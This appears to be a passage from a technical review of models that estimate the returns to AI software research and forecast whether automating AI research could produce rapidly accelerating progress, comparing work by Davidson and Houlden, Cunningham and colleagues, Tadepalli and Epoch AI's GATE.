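| More efficient training also makes AI more able | × 2 | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Post-training improves too | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| Experimental compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured rates of progress |
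| Returns get worse before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 | Assumed distance to the limits of software |

If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train a better model, with twice the effective compute. That model gets more research out of each unit of compute used to run it. The developer can also run it with √2 times less compute, which is equivalent to half a doubling in the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the two gains together are equivalent to about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give the experiments more weight and settle on 2.

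With their other median settings, this means that a tenfold gain in training efficiency makes research about four times faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. To make the conversion, a modeller can ask how many extra average researchers would match a slightly better team, then apply the same exchange rate at each further step up in ability. This way, no crowd of average researchers has to match a genius. The method assumes that the rate stays the same above the human range, but nobody knows whether it does. It might rise there, since an AI more able than any previous researcher could find ideas that nobody else could.

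The factor of 1.45 for post-training is a guess, though it roughly matches another of the paper's assumptions, that post-training shortens the doubling time of training efficiency from eight or nine months to six. The paper also notes that post-training may have sharply diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same.

Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter to account for fixed experimental compute, because they think that even growing compute has not let companies run more of the largest, most important experiments. Their own model would support a larger reduction, because in it cognitive work accounts for only half of software progress. Halving r at this step and leaving the other adjustments unchanged would give a final value of about 0.8.

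The hardware adjustment corrects for easy discoveries that became available each time researchers got bigger machines. It is based on two halving times for image recognition. OpenAI's is 16 months, measured at one fixed level of performance, and Epoch AI's broader estimate is nine months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the whole difference to growing hardware, although the nine-month estimate is so uncertain that the two figures may not really differ. They acknowledge that holding performance fixed doesn't quite hold the scale of hardware fixed, because reaching the same performance takes less hardware over time.

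The last adjustment assumes that r falls steadily as software approaches its limits. If those limits are ten orders of magnitude away, r falls by 0.17 for each order of magnitude of progress, and Davidson and Houlden expect three orders of magnitude by 2030. The size of the deduction therefore depends on when full automation arrives. In a variant that starts from present-day AI, they omit the deduction and use a median r of 1.7, with a range from 0.57 to 5.1.

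The final value of 1.2 is close to the original estimate of 1.4 only because large adjustments nearly cancel out. The two increases almost triple r, and the three reductions then cut it by 70%. The adjustment for ability alone is enough to move r across the threshold. If the last reduction stays at the same proportion, the final r is 0.6 without the adjustment for ability, 1.0 with a factor of 1.7 instead of 2, and 1.5 with a factor of 2.5.

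Davidson and Houlden get their range, 0.4 to 3.6, by dividing and multiplying the median by three. They treat equal proportional steps within it as equally likely, which puts the chance that r exceeds 1 at a little under 60%. The range is not especially wide, given that the two upward adjustments alone multiply r by 2.9.

Data on AI companies give a slightly lower r than data on computer vision. Davidson and Houlden assume that software, in their broad sense, has recently doubled every three months, or four times a year. If staff at these companies grew by 0.86 log points a year, or 1.24 doublings, r is 3.2 before the three reductions, compared with 4 for computer vision, and about 0.95 after them. This is only a partial check, since the three-month figure already includes Davidson and Houlden's guesses about ability and post-training.

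### Counting efficiency alone

Because the conversion from ability to numbers is speculative, Davidson and Houlden also estimate r for running efficiency alone. They start again from an r of 1.4. The Chinchilla study's results imply that making training four times as efficient makes running a model only two to four times as efficient, so r could fall by up to half. They estimate that r is about 1.

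They then raise it to allow for methods that directly cut the cost of running a model, such as distilling a large model into a small one, sending easier tasks to smaller models, removing parameters, storing numbers less precisely, or reusing earlier calculations. With these methods included, they put r between 1 and 2 and conclude that it is fairly likely to exceed 1 even without gains in ability.

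But this range is not comparable with the main estimate of 1.2, because it leaves out all three reductions, for fixed experimental compute, fixed hardware and worsening returns. Applying them in the same proportions lowers the range to between 0.3 and 0.6. So on Davidson and Houlden's own assumptions, the case for an explosion depends on AI becoming more able.

### A quality exponent for AI labour

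Cunningham and colleagues express the exchange rate between ability and numbers as an exponent, γ. With K for the compute that runs AI researchers and C for their capability, effective AI labour is

$$N = K\,C^{\gamma}$$

If γ is 0, ability makes no difference. The higher it is, the more ordinary AIs one better AI is worth.

The value of γ depends on the scale used to measure C. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index and set C to e raised to the power of the index, so each extra point multiplies C by about 2.72. They estimate γ at about 0.15 to 0.3, which means one more point on the index has the same effect as running 16% to 35% more AIs.

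The evidence for γ is thin. It comes from Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 study of the trade-off between training and running compute. If a model trained with more compute can match an older one while using less compute to run, the saving is the amount of running compute that the extra training replaced. Cunningham and colleagues say that the study is out of date, and that their calculation divides an estimate from one study by an estimate from another that used different tasks and generations of models.

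Comparing γ with Davidson and Houlden's factor of 2 requires an estimate of how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues find that the index rises by about 6.5 points for each log point of training compute. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, each AI then does the work of two to four of its predecessors, which is one to two doublings. Adding half a doubling for lower running costs gives 1.5 to 2.5 doublings, close to the 1.7 to 2.5 that Davidson and Houlden found.

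Two problems make this agreement less reassuring. First, as Tadepalli summarises the 2023 study, cutting running compute tenfold takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. A doubling of training compute is then worth only half a doubling to one doubling of AI labour, which implies a γ of 0.08 to 0.15. Second, the assumption that algorithms and compute have the same effect is doubtful, because some past algorithmic gains depended on larger training runs.

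The effect of ability on research as a whole also depends on how much of the work AI does. Cunningham and colleagues measure this by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, S_K. A 1% rise in capability increases total research input by γS_K per cent. With this term included, progress sustains its own acceleration if

$$r \cdot \gamma S_K \cdot 6.5 > 1$$

Cunningham and colleagues take r to be 1, so γS_K has to exceed 0.15. If γ is 0.3, AI researchers would have to account for just over half of research spending. If γ is 0.15, even the entire budget would not quite be enough. These figures assume that AI gains only in ability. If a doubling of efficiency also cuts running costs by a factor of √2, the required share falls to between 41% and 68%. They think the actual share is still low.

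A quality exponent makes the simple model more flexible, but the model still assumes that enough copies of an AI can make up for any lack of ability. With γ at 0.3, an AI ten points lower on the index can do the same research if there are 20 times as many copies. That is plausible for routine programming, but much less plausible for a task that the weaker AI can't do at all.

### Separate returns for efficiency and capability

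Tadepalli drops this assumption by dividing research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. On any task AI can do, enough AI labour can replace any amount of human labour. Across tasks, AI and human labour are complements, so too little work on one task holds back the whole project.

Two quantities then describe the state of AI. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of work that a unit of compute does on those tasks. In this model, A stands for the general level of AI technology, which determines both quantities. Let u be the share of tasks that only people can do, and X the AI labour supplied by a fixed amount of compute, Z. The model assumes that

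$$u = A^{-\mu}, \qquad X = cZA^{\eta}$$

The exponent μ determines how quickly the human-only share shrinks as the technology improves, η determines how quickly efficiency rises, and c is a constant. Research input combines AI labour with a fixed number of human researchers, L:

$$R = \left[(1-u)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + u^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

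The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. This formula applies as long as AI puts more labour into each of its tasks than people put into each of theirs. Once AI can do so many tasks that its labour per task would fall below people's, people return to some of those tasks, and research input is L + X.

However much AI labour there is, research input can't exceed

$$R_{\max} = L\,u^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

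Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61. If AI can do half of all research tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research input to about six times what people achieve alone. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times. Research input also can't exceed the total supply of labour. If the available chips supply ten times as much labour as the human researchers, research input is at most 11 times what people achieve alone, even if AI can do nearly all tasks.

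An explosion therefore requires both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling to rise fast enough. Using λ and β from the law of motion, Tadepalli defines a value of r for each:

$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}, \qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}$$

The efficiency returns, r_E, are the number of doublings of AI labour per doubling of cumulative research. This is the usual r applied to the cost of running AI. The capability returns, r_C, are the number of doublings of the ceiling per doubling of cumulative research. In the long run, progress depends on the smaller of the two and accelerates only if both exceed 1.

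If only r_E exceeds 1, AI labour becomes abundant, but the tasks left to people increasingly limit progress, which economists call the Baumol effect. If only r_C exceeds 1, AI takes over more and more tasks but has to spread its labour across them, and that labour does not grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding improvements.

An excess of one kind of return can't make up for a shortage of the other. But even when r_E is below 1, progress may still accelerate for a time. While human-only tasks are the main constraint, the pace depends mostly on how fast AI takes them over, so a high r_C can speed up progress until AI labour becomes the scarcer input.

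### Estimating capability returns from task lengths

There is no complete list of AI research tasks or record of which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates a task's difficulty from its length, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.

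The remaining step is to work out how research time is divided between short and long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that, beyond a few hours, the share of working time spent on tasks longer than T falls in proportion to

$$T^{-k}$$

Economists call this a Pareto tail. When k is 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon T lets AI take over 60% of the work that remains.

The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is growth of 1.93 log points a year. Some of this growth came from larger training runs, which would stop if compute were fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46% to software, based on an estimate that algorithmic progress added 1.27 log points a year while training compute grew 4.5-fold. Research input grew by 0.86 log points a year. Putting these together gives

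$$r_C = \frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{(1 - 0.61) \times 0.86} \approx 3.5$$

or 3.45 with unrounded inputs. Each doubling of cumulative research shrinks the human-only share by a factor of 2.5 and raises the ceiling 11-fold, when a doubling would be enough.

This is a large margin, but two of the inputs are very uncertain. The value of k comes from the 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours when METR timed them, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to all 27 timed tasks longer than one hour gives a k of 0.52, while a study of real programming work by experienced developers gives 1.87. There is no direct estimate of σ, so Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an economic model of automation by Epoch AI and allows a range of 0 to 0.83.

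The table shows the capability returns when one input changes and the others keep their baseline values, except in the last row.

| Input | Capability returns |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.45 |
| k = 0.52 | 1.4 |
| k = 1.87 | 4.9 |
| σ = 0 | 1.3 |
| σ = 0.83 | 7.9 |
| Time horizon doubles every 196 days, as in 2019–2025 | 2.3 |
| k = 0.52 and σ = 0 | 0.5 |

No single change brings r_C below 1, but the last row shows that two unfavourable changes together can.

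METR's tasks also differ from real research in having clearly defined goals, automatic scoring and little outside context. These differences do not necessarily bias r_C, which depends on how fast the time horizon grows and not on how long it is. If the horizon on messy real-world work is only a tenth as long but doubles at the same rate, the estimate stays the same. It would be too high if the horizon on messy work grew more slowly.

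### How likely both conditions are to hold

For the efficiency returns, Tadepalli divides growth in efficiency of 0.92 log points a year by the same growth in research input:

$$r_E = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

A doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress would slow down if that figure were below 2. Reducing the efficiency returns by about 6% would remove this margin. The margin also depends on the lowest of his four estimates of efficiency growth, which excludes scale-dependent gains. Dropping that estimate and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise r_E to 1.26.

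To account for the uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with randomly drawn values for efficiency growth, research growth, time-horizon growth, the software share, k and σ. He drew these values independently, but r_E and r_C are still linked because both are calculated by dividing by research growth.

| | Baseline | Median | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
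| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The median for capability is well below the baseline because the ranges for k and σ extend further down than up. In 49% of simulations, both returns exceed 1. In 37% only the capability returns do, in 7% only the efficiency returns do, and in the remaining 7% neither does.

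The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and wider or narrower ranges would change it. He stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because its returns are lower than those of capability in 80% of simulations. But this finding also depends on the capability estimate, which is based on a small number of long tasks.

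The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing the other five inputs exactly would remove only 24% of that uncertainty. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance would therefore help more than better measurements of time horizons.

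### What the two-part model leaves out

The most important omission is experimental compute. Tadepalli's model uses compute only to run AI researchers and assumes their experiments need none. Correcting for this could more than halve the efficiency returns, so an explosion would probably occur in far fewer than 49% of simulations.

The growth rates of research input and efficiency also come from different periods, and Tadepalli calls the data individually weak and somewhat cobbled together.

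Other limits could make the model too pessimistic. It defines capability as the share of human tasks that AI can do, so if an AI that can already choose research directions becomes better at it than any person, the model counts the improvement only as extra efficiency. Within a task, the model still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. Tadepalli rejects that assumption for research as a whole but considers it easier to accept for a single task. But the assumption may fail for choosing research directions, and some forecasts of an explosion depend on AI developing that skill.

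The model also does not cover full automation, because the human-only share shrinks but never reaches zero. This suits the present, when companies can observe AI taking over one task after another, but Tadepalli says that we would need a different model if AI could do all the research. With no human-only tasks left, the capability condition would no longer apply. Further gains in ability would matter only by making AI researchers better at work they could already do. Both γ and the factor of 2 from Davidson and Houlden are meant to measure this effect.

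## Putting r into a forecasting model

A value of r fixes only the ratio of λ to β, so it can't produce a forecast by itself. A modeller also has to choose λ, calculate β as λ/r, and set θ, the constant in the law of motion, so that the simulation starts at today's rate of progress.

### A worked calibration

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the world economy, follows these steps for software. It takes an r of 1.25 and a λ of 0.4 from the survey by Erdil and colleagues, whose λ comes from computer chess. This gives a β of 0.4/1.25, or 0.32. For θ, it assumes that software efficiency grows by 70% a year and that the world spends $5 billion a year on AI software research, enough for 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each. With today's efficiency set to 1, rearranging the law of motion gives

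$$\theta = g_A A^{\beta} R^{-\lambda} = 0.7 \times 1 \times (5\times10^{9})^{-0.14} \approx 0.0307$$

The exponent here is 0.14, not 0.4. *GATE* measures research input in dollars, whereas it treats the 0.4 as the response to human labour. It assumes that a 1% rise in spending adds only about 0.35% to research labour, and 0.4 × 0.35 is 0.14. (The parameter table lists 0.0625 as the default, apparently by mistake, since only 0.14 reproduces the published θ.) But β stays at 0.32, so the returns to a doubling of cumulative spending are

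$$\frac{0.14}{0.32} \approx 0.44$$

The two values of r are consistent if the conversion from dollars to labour is right, but one measures returns to spending and the other returns to labour. A reader who sees "r = 1.25" in the documentation might therefore expect much more from extra spending than the simulation produces. Suppose real spending triples every year, a continuous growth rate of 110%. Software growth starts at 70% a year and, ignoring any limits on software, would eventually slow to 48% with returns of 0.44 or rise to 137% with returns of 1.25.

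The conversion is easiest to defend while people do the research, because some of the extra money goes into higher pay. It is harder to defend once AI does most of the work and a company can buy more research labour by renting more chips. *GATE* describes a lower λ as an option for users who expect human researchers to remain a bottleneck.

The value of θ also depends on the units of research input. If a user changed λ from 0.14 to 0.4 and left θ unchanged, software would initially grow by about 23,000% a year. Measuring research input relative to its present level avoids this problem, because θ then equals today's growth rate. That rate should match the one used to estimate r. If a modeller raises r because software progress turns out to be tenfold a year, the simulation has to start at that rate too.

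### Why r should fall as software improves

Any task needs some minimum amount of computation, so a forecasting model needs an upper limit on efficiency and a rule for how progress slows as efficiency approaches it.

*GATE* multiplies the growth rate by the share of the distance to the limit that remains, measured on a logarithmic scale:

$$\frac{\log A_{\max} - \log A}{\log A_{\max} - \log A_0}$$

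Here A₀ is software efficiency at the start and A_max is its limit. Progress runs at full speed at first, slows to half speed when efficiency is halfway to the limit, and stops at the limit.

This rule weakens acceleration from the first day. Suppose a modeller uses it for a software-only feedback loop, in which research input is proportional to A. Without a limit, progress would accelerate whenever λ exceeded β. Each gain in efficiency now also brings the limit closer, so progress accelerates only if

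$$\lambda > \beta + \frac{1}{\ln(A_{\max}/A)}$$

With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32, the last term has to be below 0.08, so the limit must be at least 270,000 times today's efficiency. *GATE* gives the default limit as 10,000 times in its parameter table and 100,000 times in its text. With either limit, a software-only loop with an r of 1.25 would slow down from the start.

Davidson and Houlden use a gentler rule. Each time software doubles, they subtract a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit. If r starts above 1, progress accelerates until software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r of the distance to the limit, where r is the starting value. The table shows how long that phase lasts for limits 6, 11 and 16 orders of magnitude away, the low, middle and high values in their simulation.

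| Starting r | Share of the distance covered while r is above 1 | Limit 6 orders of magnitude away | 11 orders | 16 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 1.7 | 41% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| 2.4 | 58% | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3.6 | 72% | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

With Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 and a limit 11 orders of magnitude away, progress accelerates for almost two orders of magnitude, then slows over the rest. They say this rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early because further gains need enormous experiments, or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

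### How far away the limit is

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance by comparing AI with the human brain. They assume that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10²⁸ operations, and that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations as the person grows up and learns. Human learning would then be four orders of magnitude more efficient, though they allow for a range of two to six orders.

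They then estimate how much better than the brain a learning system could be. The largest possible gain comes from the amount of data. By the standards of the Chinchilla study, the brain has far too many connections for the data it receives in 30 years, and correcting this might give a 10- to 100,000-fold gain. Other possible gains come from studying only relevant material (3- to 10-fold), better teaching material (3- to 300-fold), escaping the brain's physical constraints (3- to 100-fold) and better learning algorithms (3- to 30-fold). With a few smaller items, the gains add up to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. They cut the top of the range to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some categories may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

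These are guesses multiplied together, and the paper calls the result a massive remaining uncertainty. It also notes that nobody has documented gains close to this size. The largest improvement it cites at a fixed level of performance is about two orders of magnitude over three years, for GPT-2.

*GATE* uses a far more cautious range of limits, from 50-fold to 10⁸-fold measured from 2025. Its default is four orders of magnitude, although two of its arguments point to much higher limits. A theoretical minimum for image recognition suggests 10 orders of magnitude of possible savings, and a comparison with the brain suggests 12. The default rests mostly on a third argument, that algorithms improved by about four orders of magnitude in the decade after 2014 and will more likely than not do so again. This argument supports expecting at least four orders of magnitude, but it is weak evidence that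 progress would stop there.

### How fast and how large the acceleration would be

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when AI takes over all research at a company, with each human researcher replaced by 30 AI copies thinking 30 times as fast. The supply of chips stays fixed. They draw four numbers at random for each run:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
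| Starting r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Response of the pace to extra parallel researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

One year of AI progress at recent rates means a tenfold gain in effective compute. Software is assumed to have supplied half of that progress and chips the other half. With chips fixed, making three years of progress in one year therefore requires six years' worth of software gains.

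The simulation gives a 57% chance that at least three years of progress fit into one year, and an 18% chance that at least ten do. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months are 41% and 12%. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently, and might be more than ten times as fast. They rule out progress 30 times as fast unless AI research moves to a fundamentally different approach.

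### Separating r from the initial speed-up

These probabilities reflect both r and the jump in speed when AI takes over research and the workforce suddenly becomes much larger and faster.

The evidence on the jump consists mostly of opinions. Five AI researchers, asked directly how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress, gave an average answer of fivefold, or tenfold for software alone. Their estimates of the separate sources of speed-up implied a 28-fold increase. Another estimate, based on how much slower researchers think they would be with a tenth of the compute, was 21-fold. Davidson and Houlden calculate a 15-fold increase from the model's equations. They chose a lower figure, eight, as their median, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easier improvements.

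We can see how much of the forecast comes from the jump by assuming that the pace stays constant after it. A speed-up of six would then be enough for three years of progress in one year, and a speed-up of 20 would be enough for ten. The last column of the table gives the chance of drawing a large enough speed-up, ignoring the limit on software.

| Progress | Time | Full simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
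|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year probabilities are almost the same with and without the feedback loop because runs with a high r speed up, runs with a low r slow down, and the two effects happen to cancel at these thresholds. r matters much more for the four-month figures, where it doubles the chance of three years' progress and accounts for the entire chance of ten years' progress.

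The next table shows the two effects separately for individual runs. It uses Davidson and Houlden's equations, with the limit set 11 years of progress away and the response to parallel researchers set to 0.3. Each entry is the number of years of AI progress in the first year after full automation.

| Starting r | Initial speed-up of 2 | Initial speed-up of 8 | Initial speed-up of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
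| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| 2.4 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| Constant pace, no limit | 1.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |

At the median settings, the feedback loop raises the first year's progress only from 4.0 years to 4.4. Doubling the starting r to 2.4 more than doubles the total and takes software almost to its limit. Halving the starting r to 0.6 leaves only a year and a half of progress, even though research starts out eight times as fast. A forecaster who sees a large jump in research speed when AI takes over has therefore learned little about whether the higher speed will last.

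### When AI improves only part of the software

Progress can also accelerate and then stall long before software reaches its overall limit. Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes "growth spurts" and expect them because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. They suggest that AI will help most where testing a change takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where testing takes many, such as designing a new type of network.

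Take again the case of two necessary training processes, of which AI can improve only one. If their compute costs add together and their efficiencies are A₁ and A₂,

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

AI improves only A₂, and s is the share of compute that this process uses, which shrinks as A₂ rises. A 1% gain in A₂ then raises overall efficiency by s per cent. Putting this into the acceleration condition of Cunningham and colleagues, with research input proportional to A, gives

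$$s > \frac{1+\beta}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.35, r is 2, well above the usual threshold. Even so, overall progress accelerates only while the AI-improved process uses more than 79% of the compute. If its share starts at 95%, the acceleration ends once overall efficiency has risen about fourfold, and improving that process can never raise overall efficiency more than 20-fold. If its share starts at 50%, overall progress never accelerates.

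One part of the software may also have a low limit of its own. If the programs that run calculations on a chip already use half of its capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient. An r estimated while AI was making those programs faster would be of little use for predicting the next stage of progress.

### When AI runs out of improvements within its reach

The limit may lie in the AI rather than in the software. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. People pick more slowly and can reach every apple. If h is the share of possible improvements within the agents' reach, the share that remains undiscovered is

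$$h\,e^{-k_H x_H - k_A x_A} + (1-h)\,e^{-k_H x_H}$$

where x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and k_H and k_A are the rates at which a unit of spending finds improvements. (The symbols differ from the original, which uses λ and r for other quantities.) Agents appear only in the first term, so spending on agents alone can never reduce the remaining share below 1 − h.

The cheapest strategy is to use agents first and switch to people when a dollar spent on either finds the same number of improvements. Suppose agents can reach 40% of the improvements and find them ten times as cheaply as people do. The company should stop using agents once they have found five-sixths of the improvements they can reach, or a third of all possible improvements. After that, people continue to find a constant proportion of what remains, as they would have without the agents. The agents therefore make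 software permanently better but don't change the long-run rate of progress.

A new generation of agents with a longer reach produces another jump. Cunningham and Shetty expect the total to look fairly smooth, because companies release models often and because human discoveries give agents new things to improve. Their model leaves out that second effect, the help agents give human researchers, and the compute experiments need.

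Their examples come mostly from attempts to train small models faster. In one, an agent run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes in two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Karpathy considered the improvements real but not groundbreaking. In a public competition to train a similar model as fast as possible, people contributed a new training method that saved 21% of the time, while two improvements credited to AI saved about 1% each. As of March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that an agent's work on a problem was worth between a week and a month of professional effort, and that a second run added much less. Agents can probably do more now, so these figures are better evidence for the pattern than for its current scale.

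The law of motion describes software with one number, A, but in the apple-picking model, two programs with equal efficiency can offer agents very different opportunities, depending on whether people or agents did the earlier work. If a modeller estimates r in the months after a new agent first works on a problem, the estimate will be too high for later months. Self-sustaining improvement is still possible, but it requires each generation of agents to extend the next generation's reach by more than the previous one did. That depends on how many improvements lie just above the agents' present reach.

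### Feedback through chips and revenue

The simulations so far hold the supply of chips fixed, but more capable AI earns more money, and companies spend much of it on chips to train AI and to run experiments and AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) analyses networks of such feedback loops. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the paper finds that the loops together can sustain acceleration even when the software loop can't do so alone.

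The general condition uses a matrix that records how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other input. Progress accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of all the loops, exceeds 1. A simpler form is available if capability is proportional to effective compute, data is plentiful, and investment in chips rises in proportion to output. Progress then accelerates if

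$$r\,e + y + r\,y\,S > 1$$

Here e is the percentage by which research input rises when capability rises by 1%, y is the percentage by which output rises, and S is compute's share of research spending. The first term represents the software loop. In the second loop, higher output pays for larger training runs, and in the third, it pays for more experiments and more AI researchers.

Suppose r is 1, e is 0.5, y is 0.3 and S is 0.7. The software loop has a strength of only 0.5, so it would die away by itself. The other two loops add 0.3 and 0.21, bringing the total to 1.01. These values are illustrative, and Cunningham and colleagues say there is little direct evidence on how much capability raises output. "Output" can mean the whole economy or a single company's revenue, and the loop through company revenue is already visible in the growth of AI companies' spending.

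These loops are slower than the software loop. Better software immediately improves every chip a company owns, while *GATE* assumes that better hardware designs improve only newly made chips. *GATE* also assumes that the cost of adding chips rises steeply when the stock grows quickly, because factories take about two years to build. An r below 1 makes a sudden software-only explosion unlikely, but it doesn't rule out acceleration over several years. A forecast that reports only whether r exceeds 1 leaves out that possibility.

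### Carrying uncertainty into the forecast

Running the model once with a central value of r is misleading, because the outcome doesn't rise in proportion to r. With an initial speed-up of eight, the three runs above (r = 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4) average 5.4 years of progress, while the central run gives 4.4. It is better to draw r many times from a distribution and report the spread of outcomes, as Davidson and Houlden do with their range of 0.4 to 3.6.

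The inputs also depend on each other. Davidson and Houlden draw r and the response to parallel researchers independently, even though λ affects both. They argue that past data constrain only r, so a higher λ has to come with a higher β. That argument is sound, but it doesn't cover the initial speed-up. A severe shortage of compute for experiments would reduce r, the initial speed-up and the response to parallel researchers together. Independent draws therefore produce too few runs in which everything goes slowly or everything goes fast.

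A modeller must also avoid correcting for the same thing twice. In Davidson and Houlden's variant that starts from present-day AI, AI's contribution grows over five years. They use an r of 1.7 there instead of 1.2, because the lower value already accounts for easy improvements being used up, which the simulation models directly. For the same reason, they place the limit three orders of magnitude further away.

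Another version accounts for the time it takes to train each new model. When progress speeds up, a company must use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. The table compares the results.

| Version | 3 years in 1 year | 10 years in 1 year | 3 years in 4 months | 10 years in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With retraining time | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
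| With gradual automation | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

Under gradual automation, the chance of three years' progress in one year barely changes, while the chance of ten years' progress nearly doubles. Davidson and Houlden attribute this mainly to the higher r and the more distant limit. The forecast for moderate acceleration is therefore fairly stable across these versions, but the one for extreme acceleration depends heavily on inputs that nobody can measure well.

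### Whether precise simulations mislead

Critics of such models object that running guesses through a simulation makes them look like measurements. A probability of 57%, for example, mostly reflects the ranges the modellers chose. Readers may remember the number but not the assumptions behind it, which are harder to find in a sophisticated model.

Davidson and Houlden largely accept this. They list "garbage in, garbage out" among the model's limitations, call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and write that "at most one significant figure should be taken seriously". They let readers enter their own values in an online version. They argue that the broad conclusion holds across the versions they tried and is still informative, because much of the earlier debate was between people who dismissed an intelligence explosion and people who expected an extreme one.

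This reply handles uncertainty about inputs better than uncertainty about equations. All three versions use the same rule for how r falls, and the choice of rule can matter as much as r itself. With an r of 1.25, a λ of 0.4 and a limit 100,000 times today's efficiency, progress accelerates until software is ten times better under Davidson and Houlden's rule, but slows from the first day under the rule in *GATE*. Drawing r from a wider distribution would not reveal this difference, so careful forecasters should also run the model with more than one rule for how r falls as software approaches the limit.

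## Checking r against evidence from AI laboratories

Some AI companies now report that their models are improving faster than before. This can happen even if r is not above 1, because AI help can speed up research once before diminishing returns slow it down again. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only when AI is enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs.

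### One speed-up, two paths

Suppose two companies have each been tripling software efficiency every year. AI then takes over their research and immediately doubles its pace, while their supply of chips stops growing. The companies differ only in r, which is 0.8 at one and 1.3 at the other after any correction for fixed experimental compute. The table uses the law of motion with λ = 0.7 and gives pace relative to the years before the speed-up.

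| Time since the speed-up | Pace, r = 0.8 | Pace, r = 1.3 | Total efficiency gain, r = 0.8 | Total efficiency gain, r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | – | – |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.7-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 3.1 | 6.4-fold | 15-fold |
| 2 years | 1.1 | 6.9 | 26-fold | 2,100-fold |

The paths are hard to tell apart for the first three months but clearly different after a year. The company with the lower r stays above its old pace for 2.6 years.

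An evaluator who measured only the first-year average would find a pace of 1.7 at one company and 2.5 at the other. The best published estimate for a real company has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes both.

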